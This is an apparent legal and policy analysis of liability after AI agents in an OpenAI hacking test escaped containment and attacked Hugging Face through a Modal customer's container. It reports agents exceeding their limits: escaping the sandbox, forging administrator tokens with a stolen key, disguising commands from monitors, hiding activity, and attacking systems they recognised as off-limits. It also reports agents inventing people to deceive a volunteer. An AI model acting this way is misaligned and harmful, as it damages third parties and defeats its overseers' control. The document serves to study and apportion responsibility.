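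Modal could also reply that the people suing in the Virginia, Quebec and California cases were those whose data the company had stored or handled. The Quebec judge relied on a statute about holding personal information. Hugging Face had not entrusted data to Modal or its tenant, and it complains that the agents used their machine to attack it. The rulings show that a duty can exist without a contract, but not that it extends to anyone a customer's machine might be used to attack.

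### Changing a default without admitting fault

AWS and Snowflake made their products safer while denying that the products had been at fault. Microsoft accepted responsibility, but almost a year after it had agreed to supply the extra logs. Providers can change a default without first losing a case or admitting a mistake.

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. California has a similar rule. Without such rules, companies might leave a dangerous product alone for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault. A plaintiff can sometimes use the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company disputes that.

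The same reasoning applies to Modal's clearer list of customer duties and its control for blocking addresses without a login. These changes suggest that the protections were not very hard to provide, but they don't prove that Modal was careless in July. How hard the protections were to provide matters more to a regulator choosing a rule than to a court deciding who should pay for past harm.

Public pressure seems to have affected how quickly the providers acted. Microsoft changed its policy on logs within about a week of a breach that embarrassed the US government. Snowflake took months, and AWS, which had one famous victim and a customer to blame, took four years to change the default. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and changing a metadata service, unlike supplying extra logs, can break old programs. But they give some support to the case for a legal duty, because a provider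 may not hurry when the victim is small and there is little publicity. Modal's tenant is still anonymous, and most of the publicity about July has concerned OpenAI.

### An attacker who can pay

In each earlier case, the victims had no realistic way to recover their losses from the attacker. The Ontario plaintiffs named Thompson as a defendant, and a jury convicted her in 2022, but no individual could compensate 100 million people. US prosecutors charged two men over the Snowflake thefts, and a civil claim against them would have faced the same problem. An American civil court could not practically reach the hackers who read the State Department's email.

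Lawyers and regulators therefore had to choose between the customer and the provider, because nobody else could pay. This probably made both look more central than they would have if a rich company had carried out the attack. OpenAI has admitted that the agents in July were its own, and it could easily afford to cover Hugging Face's losses. Following the Capital One approach and dividing the whole bill between Modal and its tenant would leave out OpenAI, the party with the most control.

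The earlier cases are a closer match when nobody knows whose agent it is, as happened for a week in July, when Hugging Face could identify Modal but not the company behind the agents. They would match even more closely if an agent belonged to a criminal group or a bankrupt lab. Even then, the tenant might be far less able to pay than Capital One or AT&T was.

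## Who was able to detect and stop the agents

A duty to stop an escaped agent does little good if the company responsible can't detect the agent or can't shut it down. OpenAI had the earliest warnings and was the only company that could shut the agents down, but Hugging Face interrupted the attack first. Modal and its tenant could close the container that the agents used as a relay. Neither has said when it learned that anything was wrong.

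### A timeline of alerts and responses

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's first notice. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | OpenAI | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in Artifactory |
| About 26 May | OpenAI | A team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
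| 5 July | OpenAI | Staff find that agents have taken over Artifactory, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| 9 July | Modal's tenant | Agents take over the container |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face | A server first discloses secrets to the agents |
| 13 July, by 14:14 | Hugging Face | The security team cuts the agents off |
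| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The companies link their two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | Modal | The company confirms that the agents used a customer's application |

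### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI has not said what its team did after noticing the message board in May. Willison (2026) suggested that a lab could easily miss such activity, because it trains a new model on thousands of tasks in parallel and only a few agents were leaving notes. That may explain why nobody acted in May, but it doesn't explain what happened in late June.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. They therefore knew most of the important facts, but apparently not that agents had become administrators of Artifactory the day before. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

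The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week and lost it only after overloading the service. Staff opened an incident on 5 July, found an administrator account that the agents had created, and had a rebuilt Artifactory running about five and a half hours later. They also removed the agents' shared login and blocked the routes the agents had used. But the leaders of incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. The repair fixed one flaw in Artifactory but did not address the agents' habit of looking for flaws. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild.

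The alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and concerned an attack on OpenAI itself. Staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine there. OpenAI had more power over the agents than any other company, but it needed days to stop them all. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, then found another version still running on 29 July.

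All three of OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on weekends, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, so a duty to respond only during office hours would have been nearly useless.

### How Hugging Face cut them off

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. It has not published the hour of detection. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools issued warnings during the attack, but Hugging Face did not raise their priority or connect them in time. It has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed it down.

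The agents were also harder to notice at Hugging Face than at OpenAI, where an outage had exposed their takeover of Artifactory. Whenever they sent Hugging Face's cloud service a destructive command, they asked it only to simulate the command, according to an employee cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). They passed instructions through well-known public websites and encrypted much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, according to noze.

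The last action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team had cut the agents' network access. Wijk and colleagues found support for that date in OpenAI's transcripts, but also found that many agents, including every central coordinator that they identified, had stopped early on 12 July. They could not tell why. The cut-off was therefore only part of the reason the attack faded, but it still mattered because the remaining agents had downloaded private source code in the first hour of 13 July.

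Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. It had no way to stop the agents at OpenAI, where the tests continued.

### What Modal and the tenant have not said

Hugging Face contacted Modal during its response, but neither company has published when that happened or when the container was closed. Nobody has said whether Modal had already noticed the traffic, who told the tenant, or whether the tenant noticed first. Modal declined to comment to Axios on the application's connection to CyberGym. Its public confirmation came in a statement to Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters on 28 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI said the same day that it would notify the owners of the outside services directly, so Hugging Face probably reached Modal before OpenAI did.

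Some records survived, but the timeline Schneier quotes does not show whether Modal or the tenant gave Hugging Face access to the agent logs in the container. Those logs recorded what the agents did. Modal has not said whether it kept a separate record of who connected to the container and when.

A record of connections might settle when the agents first ran commands with full control of the container and whether the application required a key. noze dates the first such commands to 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates its first confirmed instance to 11:34. OpenAI says the application required no authentication, but it also lists agents sharing a "CyberGym API key" for it that morning. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, likewise describes a weak key. If the application did check a key, the tenant could have cancelled it and may have had a record of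 its use.

The tenant's limits on outbound traffic are also unknown, but they did not stop the agents from using the container as a relay.

### How long each stage took

| Stage | Length | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| First alert (27 June) to escape (8 July) | About 11 days | OpenAI |
| Escape to cut-off (13 July) | 5 days and 14 hours | OpenAI and Hugging Face; Modal and the tenant in part |
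| Cut-off to attribution (20 July) | About 7 days | OpenAI and Hugging Face; perhaps Modal |

OpenAI could have prevented the July escape during the 11 days by pausing the tests until it understood what the agents were doing. This window is about 43 days if counted from the team's observation in May, and just over two days if counted from the discovery of the takeover on 5 July. No outsider could have acted in this period. JFrog learned of the first flaw on 6 July, after OpenAI had shut the service down.

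OpenAI could also have ended the next stage at any point if it had known that its agents were online. Hugging Face had less time, because its first server leaked secrets more than three days after the escape. The cut-off came about 58 hours later, and Hugging Face could have avoided much of that delay by handling its own alerts faster.

Modal and the tenant had an earlier opportunity to stop the agents than Hugging Face did. According to OpenAI's dates, agents were running code in the container about 44 hours before that first disclosure. Closing the container then would have made the attack harder, though the agents still had Artifactory and other routes. This supports giving a provider and tenant a duty to act on signs of misuse, but a court would need to know what signs they had before finding that they breached that duty.

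OpenAI probably had the best chance to shorten the last stage. On 16 July Hugging Face publicly described a swarm of agents that seemed to use a tool for security research, working from many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had been running thousands of hacking agents in sandboxes and had found some of them attacking its own systems. When it contacted Hugging Face the next day, it asked only whether its data was safe. Searching Artifactory for Hugging Face credentials would probably have revealed the connection, because agents had posted some on the message board on 11 July.

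Seetharaman and colleagues cited an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI had noticed its agents only after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI. OpenAI said at the time that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. Dates OpenAI later gave confirmed that the attack was contained before the company noticed its agents.

### Can victims be expected to notice?

Hugging Face may be an unusually capable victim. It had automated detection, a security team and enough computing power to run its own AI model on the evidence. But of the three organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into, two had noticed nothing when Anthropic first reached them, and a later passage in Anthropic's post implies that the third had missed the intrusion too. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them.

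One of the three was a security company that scans software for malicious code. PyPI's automated systems, by contrast, caught and removed the package that an agent had used to break into that company. They could flag the package as dangerous without information about whether an AI had written it, or whose AI it was. This is encouraging evidence that platforms will detect some attacks, although the removal came too late for the systems that had already run the code.

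Small intrusions are also easy to miss. According to Lowenstein's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI's agents did nothing in two outside accounts except read them. The accounts' owners would see no missing files or unexpected bill, and nobody has reported that either owner noticed.

These cases are too few to give a detection rate, and they exclude intrusions that both the lab and the victim missed. But they make it hard to defend relying mainly on victims and tenants. Anthropic had missed its agents' break-ins too, but the evidence was already in its records. It needed only a reason to search them, and once it did, it found all three break-ins within two days.

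### Finding out whose agent it is

A victim can usually trace a machine's internet address to the company that hosts it, such as Modal, but the address doesn't show which lab's agent is using the machine. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but no public directory lists the agents that labs are testing, and there was no agreed way to ask every lab to check whether its agents were responsible.

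The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents partly by accident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. It is not clear when Hugging Face had found the name, or whether anyone could have recognised it as OpenAI's. If the name was recognisable, Hugging Face may have had the information to identify the source of the attack for days.

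A shared incident contact could make that exchange deliberate. The victim would cancel its stolen credentials and send the labs a fingerprint of each one, which identifies the credential without revealing it. Each lab would search its logs for a match. In July this might have identified OpenAI within hours of the cut-off. In 2025 the largest labs agreed, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That agreement could be a starting point, but victims and providers outside the group would need a way to use it.

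The arrangement would depend on labs answering honestly and promptly. A lab that reports a match may be admitting to an expensive accident, so it has a reason to search slowly unless the law requires it to report. Labs would also have to guard against competitors who send false queries to learn about their tests. A neutral organisation could check each query and record when the labs replied.

### Identifiers for agents

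Another approach is to make agents identifiable. Alan Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, partly so that people know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company and to collect incident reports.

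Some agents already carry a form of identification. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs each web request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to AI agents, mainly to help organisations control the agents they use themselves.

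Signatures work best for agents that are supposed to be on the internet. The July agents were not, so OpenAI had little reason to give them signatures. If its network had signed every outgoing request, including those Artifactory sent, the tenant's application would have received signed requests, but the programs the agents ran in the container would still have contacted Hugging Face without a signature. Hugging Face would have had to ask Modal about those requests, and Modal or the tenant would have needed a record of the original request. An ordinary log of internet addresses might have worked almost as well as signatures.

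The agents sometimes also sent requests through a website-testing service and a screenshot service, and the company behind each one would have had to keep records and answer questions. Websites could refuse all unsigned automated requests, but that would also block many harmless programs, and criminals running their own models would have no reason to sign honestly.

An agent could also steal the key that another company uses to sign its messages. In July agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its login tokens and used it to make themselves administrator tokens. An identifier is therefore a useful lead but weak proof of guilt. A lab should keep its signing keys on a system that its agents can't reach.

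Websites can publish a contact for security problems in a standard file called security.txt. Labs could use the same standard to publish a contact for urgent reports about their agents, though victims would still have to work out which lab to call. Hugging Face's file now includes a joking message to AI agents, which Willison quoted in September, saying that the CyberGym benchmark is publicly available and that there is "no need to hack us". The message might divert an agent that is only looking for the benchmark, but it would probably not have stopped the July agents, many of which recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

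### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI published a plan in August covering security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. It is barring high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and putting two separate layers of network controls around them. Supporting services such as package stores must not offer a way around those controls. OpenAI will also use its own models to look for weaknesses, and plant decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them.

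The largest change to monitoring is that OpenAI is checking the written reasoning of more models as they work. It had mostly monitored this reasoning in its internal coding agents. It is now extending the checks to training and testing, and aims to cover every model with access to tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour.

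OpenAI says that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Even if the estimate is right, the page might have come after the agents escaped or took over the tenant's container.

Monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had disguised the commands they ran. The examples they saw were small tests, and the agents' preparations remained visible. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different attempts. Until OpenAI explains the difference, relying on transcripts alone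 would be unwise.

The new rules for responding to an alert may matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the run continue. The new rule would have required them to stop it, if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious. OpenAI is also defining who can decide to pause an activity and developing tools to halt a whole category of tests at once. It wants to add automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page.

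In August, much of this was still under development. The plan also gives outsiders a small role. OpenAI says it will clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it does not describe a contact that a provider or victim could ask whether an attacking agent belongs to OpenAI.

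## How liability law would divide the loss

Hugging Face has no plans to sue, but it or its insurer still could. Experts told the Independent Tribune that lawsuits over runaway agents would most likely be for negligence. To win, Hugging Face would have to show that a defendant owed it a duty of care and breached it, that harm of this kind was foreseeable, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates such a loss. OpenAI would have difficulty contesting most of these points. Its best defence is probably on the last point, because American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss.

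Negligence law varies by state. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's rules would probably govern a claim against it, though a court might apply New York law to Modal.

### Duty

California's Civil Code makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. OpenAI was running the agents, so it would struggle to argue that it owed no duty of care to the people the agents might attack.

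The tenant and Modal can argue that they only failed to stop someone else. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who did not create a danger usually has no duty to protect the victim from a third party, unless it has a special relationship with one of them. Hugging Face would answer that the tenant created a danger by putting a machine that ran programs for strangers on the internet. Hugging Face's argument seems stronger, since the same machine would have endangered hardly anyone if it had required a login.

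Hugging Face would find it harder to win a claim against Modal over a slow shutdown than over an unsafe default, because it would be accusing Modal of failing to help rather than of creating the risk through its own design. The closest comparison may be a landlord whose tenant keeps a vicious dog. In *Uccello v. Laudenslayer* (1975), a California appeals court held that such a landlord can owe a duty to the tenant's visitors, but only if the landlord actually knows about the dog and has the power to have it removed. Modal had the power to close the container, so on this reasoning its duty would have begun when it learned of the attack. This is another reason why the missing date of Hugging Face's first message to Modal matters.

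### Breach

A defendant breaches its duty if it leaves out a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, given what the precaution costs and how likely and serious the harm is. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026), Colin Zick, a lawyer at Foley Hoag, argued that OpenAI's conduct was starting to look like a breach. He pointed to its decision to switch off the safety filters and run models with hacking skills in an environment that failed to contain them.

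Switching off the filters would not prove much by itself, because labs and government testers routinely do so to learn what a model can do. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI did this with a single package store between the agents and the internet, and kept going after the alert on 27 June. A pause would have delayed the tests by a few days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also concluded from OpenAI's own account that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

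OpenAI could reply that its precautions were normal for the industry. American courts treat that as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Although few tugs carried radios at the time, the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

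The tenant's breach is simpler to describe, because the tenant left out a login that would have taken minutes to add. Modal's breach is the hardest to establish, because Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable provider would have changed the default on an existing product by July or responded faster to whatever warning Modal received.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Breaking into a stranger's servers would surely qualify. The victim of a more secretive lab would need the doctrine, but Hugging Face might not, because OpenAI has published so much about the July incident.

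### What OpenAI could have foreseen

In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", naming impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. According to a Lawfare article, OpenAI's first disclosure had a similar emphasis, describing neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox.

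The combination may have been new, but OpenAI had met each part of it before:

- **Impossible tasks.** According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the unsolved ExploitGym tasks had already defeated all its models before the incident. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task had also tried, unsuccessfully, to get online by attacking Artifactory.
- **Persistence.** OpenAI trained the research model to persist, and gave some of the agents far more reasoning time than its public products allow.
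- **Messages.** OpenAI staff had noticed the message board in May and again in June.

A smaller version of the July attack happened on 13 May, when an agent missing a file for a training task used someone's exposed credential to check whether it was on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said that anyone noticed at the time. Its investigators later searched millions of training and test runs, so the company can fairly say that one odd run was easy to overlook. That explanation doesn't cover 27 June, because staff were looking at the relevant run that day.

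The benchmark's own paper may have been another warning. Seldo notes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that it appeared on 11 May with OpenAI staff among its authors, and that it described agents attacking flaws other than the one assigned. By Seldo's account, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them did not count because it had used a different flaw. This is limited evidence, because using the wrong flaw within an exercise is very different from breaking into another company, and the July attack surprised even one of the benchmark's creators. The contents of the test may be stronger evidence. *ExploitGym* (2026) uses real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which many sandboxes depend. A company that asks agents to attack such software has reason to expect that they might also succeed against a package store.

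After July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

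These figures can't show what OpenAI should have foreseen, because the actions took place from 25 to 28 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also did not escape, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access. The 8% figure is not a general rate, because the runs were not independent (some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind) and AISI had accidentally made the task look impossible in some runs. OpenAI could cite the study in its defence, because AISI's specialists said they had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

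The study matters more for the next case than for OpenAI's. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) predicted that after July, another organisation would find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the consequences. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm depends on how precisely a court describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that about 700 agents would join an attack on Hugging Face. But by the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents get online without permission, so a court that asked only about unauthorized intrusions would probably find them foreseeable.

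### Causation and other people's wrongs

Courts usually begin by asking whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If OpenAI's containment had held, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face.

The tenant has a real argument, because the agents had other routes to the internet. In response, Hugging Face would cite OpenAI's description of the application as a "launchpad" for reading files and running code inside its systems. A court might also hold the tenant responsible for only part of the damage, such as the data that the agents took after using the container to join Hugging Face's private network. That would require evidence of which commands went through the container.

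A claim over Modal's response could be worth very little. If Hugging Face contacted Modal at about the time it cut the agents off from its own systems, even a very slow shutdown by Modal would have added little to Hugging Face's loss. A claim over Modal's defaults would not have this problem, but it would face the same problem as a claim against the tenant.

Each defendant could also argue that someone else's later wrongful act was a superseding cause, which breaks the chain of causation and frees the earlier careless party from liability. Courts generally reject this argument when the risk of that later act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't escape liability for a theft by arguing that the stranger committed it.

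This reasoning mostly works against the tenant. A login is meant to keep intruders out, so an intruder's arrival does not obviously break the chain of causation, although some courts have excused owners who left their keys in a car that was then stolen. Modal is one step further removed from the damage, which required both a tenant's mistake and an intruder, but a provider can foresee that the two will sometimes coincide.

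OpenAI could point to the tenant's missing login and Hugging Face's own weaknesses. Carelessness online is foreseeable, so neither is likely to break the chain of causation, but both could reduce what OpenAI finally pays. OpenAI could also argue that the agents departed from their instructions. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability, lists such deviation among the factors that should matter when an agent causes harm, along with control, authorization, reliance and foreseeability. Deviation helps OpenAI most, since it had assigned each agent a specific target. Its control over the agents and the warnings it had received count against it.

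### Purely financial loss

Hugging Face's biggest legal problem may be the kind of loss it suffered. American courts often bar negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is financial, largely because one accident could otherwise lead to a huge number of claims. If a careless driver hits a shop, the owner can claim for the damaged wall and usually for the business lost during repairs. If the driver instead hits a bridge and customers can't reach the shop, the owner usually can't claim for the lost business.

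California's Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A huge leak at an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles had driven thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The court rejected the businesses' claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the gas company.

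Hugging Face could argue that its property was damaged, because agents took control of its machines and it had to rebuild them. Courts have disagreed about whether this sort of harm is physical, mostly in disputes over insurance. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona decided that computers that had lost their programming were physically damaged, even though the hardware still worked. Three years later a federal appeals court ruled that data and software are not tangible property. If a court agreed with Hugging Face, its repair costs would be ordinary property damages.

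It could also ask for an exception. California courts sometimes allow a claim for financial loss after considering how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and how blameworthy that conduct was. They also consider whether the defendant's dealings were meant to affect the victim, and OpenAI's test was not. But the fear of endless claims is weaker here than after the gas leak, because the agents entered the systems of a few identifiable organisations. A court could compensate those organisations without compensating every business inconvenienced by Hugging Face's troubles.

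Ramakrishnan would have courts go further and extend the duty of care to financial injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would give Hugging Face a claim for the break-in while keeping the general rule for ordinary mistakes. No court appears to have adopted the idea, so Hugging Face would be asking a judge to make new law.

### California's AB 316

*Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. OpenAI therefore could not use that argument to answer a negligence claim in California.

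Legislators were acting early, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the Senate's vote, found no case in which a defendant had avoided liability by blaming the AI itself. In its main example, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded a passenger C$812.02 over the chatbot's bad advice about a discount.

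Business groups worried that the bill would stop a company from presenting any evidence about what an AI system did, so the final text, now Civil Code section 1714.46, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI can't blame its agents instead of itself, but it can argue that no reasonable lab would have predicted what they did, or that a tenant's missing login made the damage worse. A skilled lawyer could present much of the forbidden argument as one about foreseeability, but the company would then have to explain the warnings it received in May and June.

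The law may treat the defendants differently. Modal and its tenant did not develop or modify OpenAI's agents, and it would be odd to say they "used" agents that had taken over the tenant's container. So they could probably still argue that the agents' independent conduct broke the chain of causation.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Hugging Face could avoid the rule on financial loss by suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Congressional Research Service confirms that victims of offences under the act can bring civil claims. Under the act, loss includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, so a company that rebuilt its machines and hired forensic specialists would easily pass the $5,000 minimum.

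Intent is the difficulty in applying the U.S. Code's three offences for damaging a computer. The first requires the offender to knowingly transmit a program or command and to intend the damage. The other two apply only to a person who "intentionally accesses" the computer without authorization. Given that access, the second requires the person to cause damage recklessly, while the third requires only that damage and loss result. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

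Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that OpenAI could still be liable under the recklessness offence because it disabled safeguards on agents that could reach the outside world. They note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Their argument deals well with recklessness about the damage but leaves the problem of intentional access mostly unsolved.

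Schneier asked how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which spread out of control across the early internet after a graduate student, Robert Morris, released it in 1988. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to cause damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, which Cohen and colleagues also cite, Porsche likewise meant to access its customers' cars when it sent them an update that allegedly had unintended effects. OpenAI, by contrast, sent its agents to attack a target inside a test, so a plaintiff would need evidence that people at the company knew the agents were entering outside systems, or deliberately avoided finding out.

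A presidential order from June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. As of early December, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI.

In the most important recent ruling on agents and hacking law, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled an order keeping Perplexity's AI assistant off Amazon's shopping site. The assistant is part of a web browser and can use websites for the browser's owner. Amazon had sued Perplexity and won the order, but on 4 August 2026 the appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its case because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

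Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says much depended on the product's design. The assistant sent screenshots of the customer's screen to Perplexity, which returned instructions, and only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the court left open what would happen if an AI company's machines contacted a website directly, or if the company had more control over the agent.

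OpenAI's case differs on both points, because no customer was giving the orders and its agents worked from its own machines. Some of their traffic passed through the tenant's container, but the tenant, unlike Amazon's shopper, had not asked them to do anything. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person using it. That would settle who accessed Hugging Face's systems, but not whether the access was intentional.

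The ruling is also preliminary, and the court expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the body of law that includes negligence. It interpreted California's computer crime law the same way as the federal act, but California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law. The nonprofit LASST is suing OpenAI under the California law in a state court, which could interpret it differently.

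### Dividing a $10 million loss

If several defendants were careless, a jury would assign each a percentage of the fault, without a formula for doing so. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

In a hypothetical case, a victim loses $10 million, and a jury finds the lab 60% at fault, the tenant 20%, the provider 10% and the victim 10%. The tenant owes $2 million but can pay only $200,000.

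If each party pays only its own share, the victim collects $6 million from the lab, $1 million from the provider and $0.2 million from the tenant, or $7.2 million in all. The victim bears its own $1 million share and the $1.8 million that the tenant can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim still loses its own share but collects the other $9 million, because the lab and the provider have to cover the tenant's shortfall.

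States differ on how to divide the $1.8 million shortfall. A California appeals court decided in 1983 that the defendants who can pay should split a missing share in proportion to their fault. The lab's fault here is six times the provider's, so the lab would pay about $1.54 million and the provider about $0.26 million. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant more than 50% at fault, so the lab would cover the whole shortfall. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, a careless victim would also absorb part of it.

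| Rule (millions of dollars) | Lab pays | Provider pays | Tenant pays | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 7.20 |
| Joint liability, shortfall split between lab and provider | 7.54 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 9.00 |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | 7.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 9.00 |
| Shortfall split with the victim as well | 7.35 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 8.78 |
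| Joint liability, provider not at fault | 8.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 9.00 |

The last row assumes that the jury moves the provider's 10% to the lab. The victim collects the same amount, but the lab bears the whole shortfall. If each party paid only its own share, the victim would still get $7.2 million. The jury might instead divide the provider's 10% among everyone else in proportion to their fault. The victim would then bear about 11% of the fault and collect about $8.9 million under joint liability or $6.9 million without it.

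California would probably use the version in the second row. In 1986 its voters limited joint liability for losses such as pain and suffering, but kept it for economic losses. Hugging Face's loss is entirely economic, which makes its claim hard to bring but would make the money easier to collect if it won.

The choice of rule matters far more if nobody ever finds out which lab's agent it was. If the percentages of fault stay the same and each party pays only its own share, the victim collects $1.2 million. Under joint liability, it can still collect $9 million, but $8.8 million of that comes from a provider that was 10% at fault.

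A settlement could also leave the provider with a large bill. Suppose the lab settles early for $5 million. In California, that reduces the victim's claim against the other defendants to $4 million. The tenant pays its $0.2 million, and the provider could owe the remaining $3.8 million. If a judge has approved the settlement as made in good faith, the provider can't recover any of that from the lab. The provider could object that the settlement was too low, but a judge might well accept $5 million from a defendant whose likely share was $6 million. Every defendant therefore has a reason to avoid settling last.

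### Europe's new product rules

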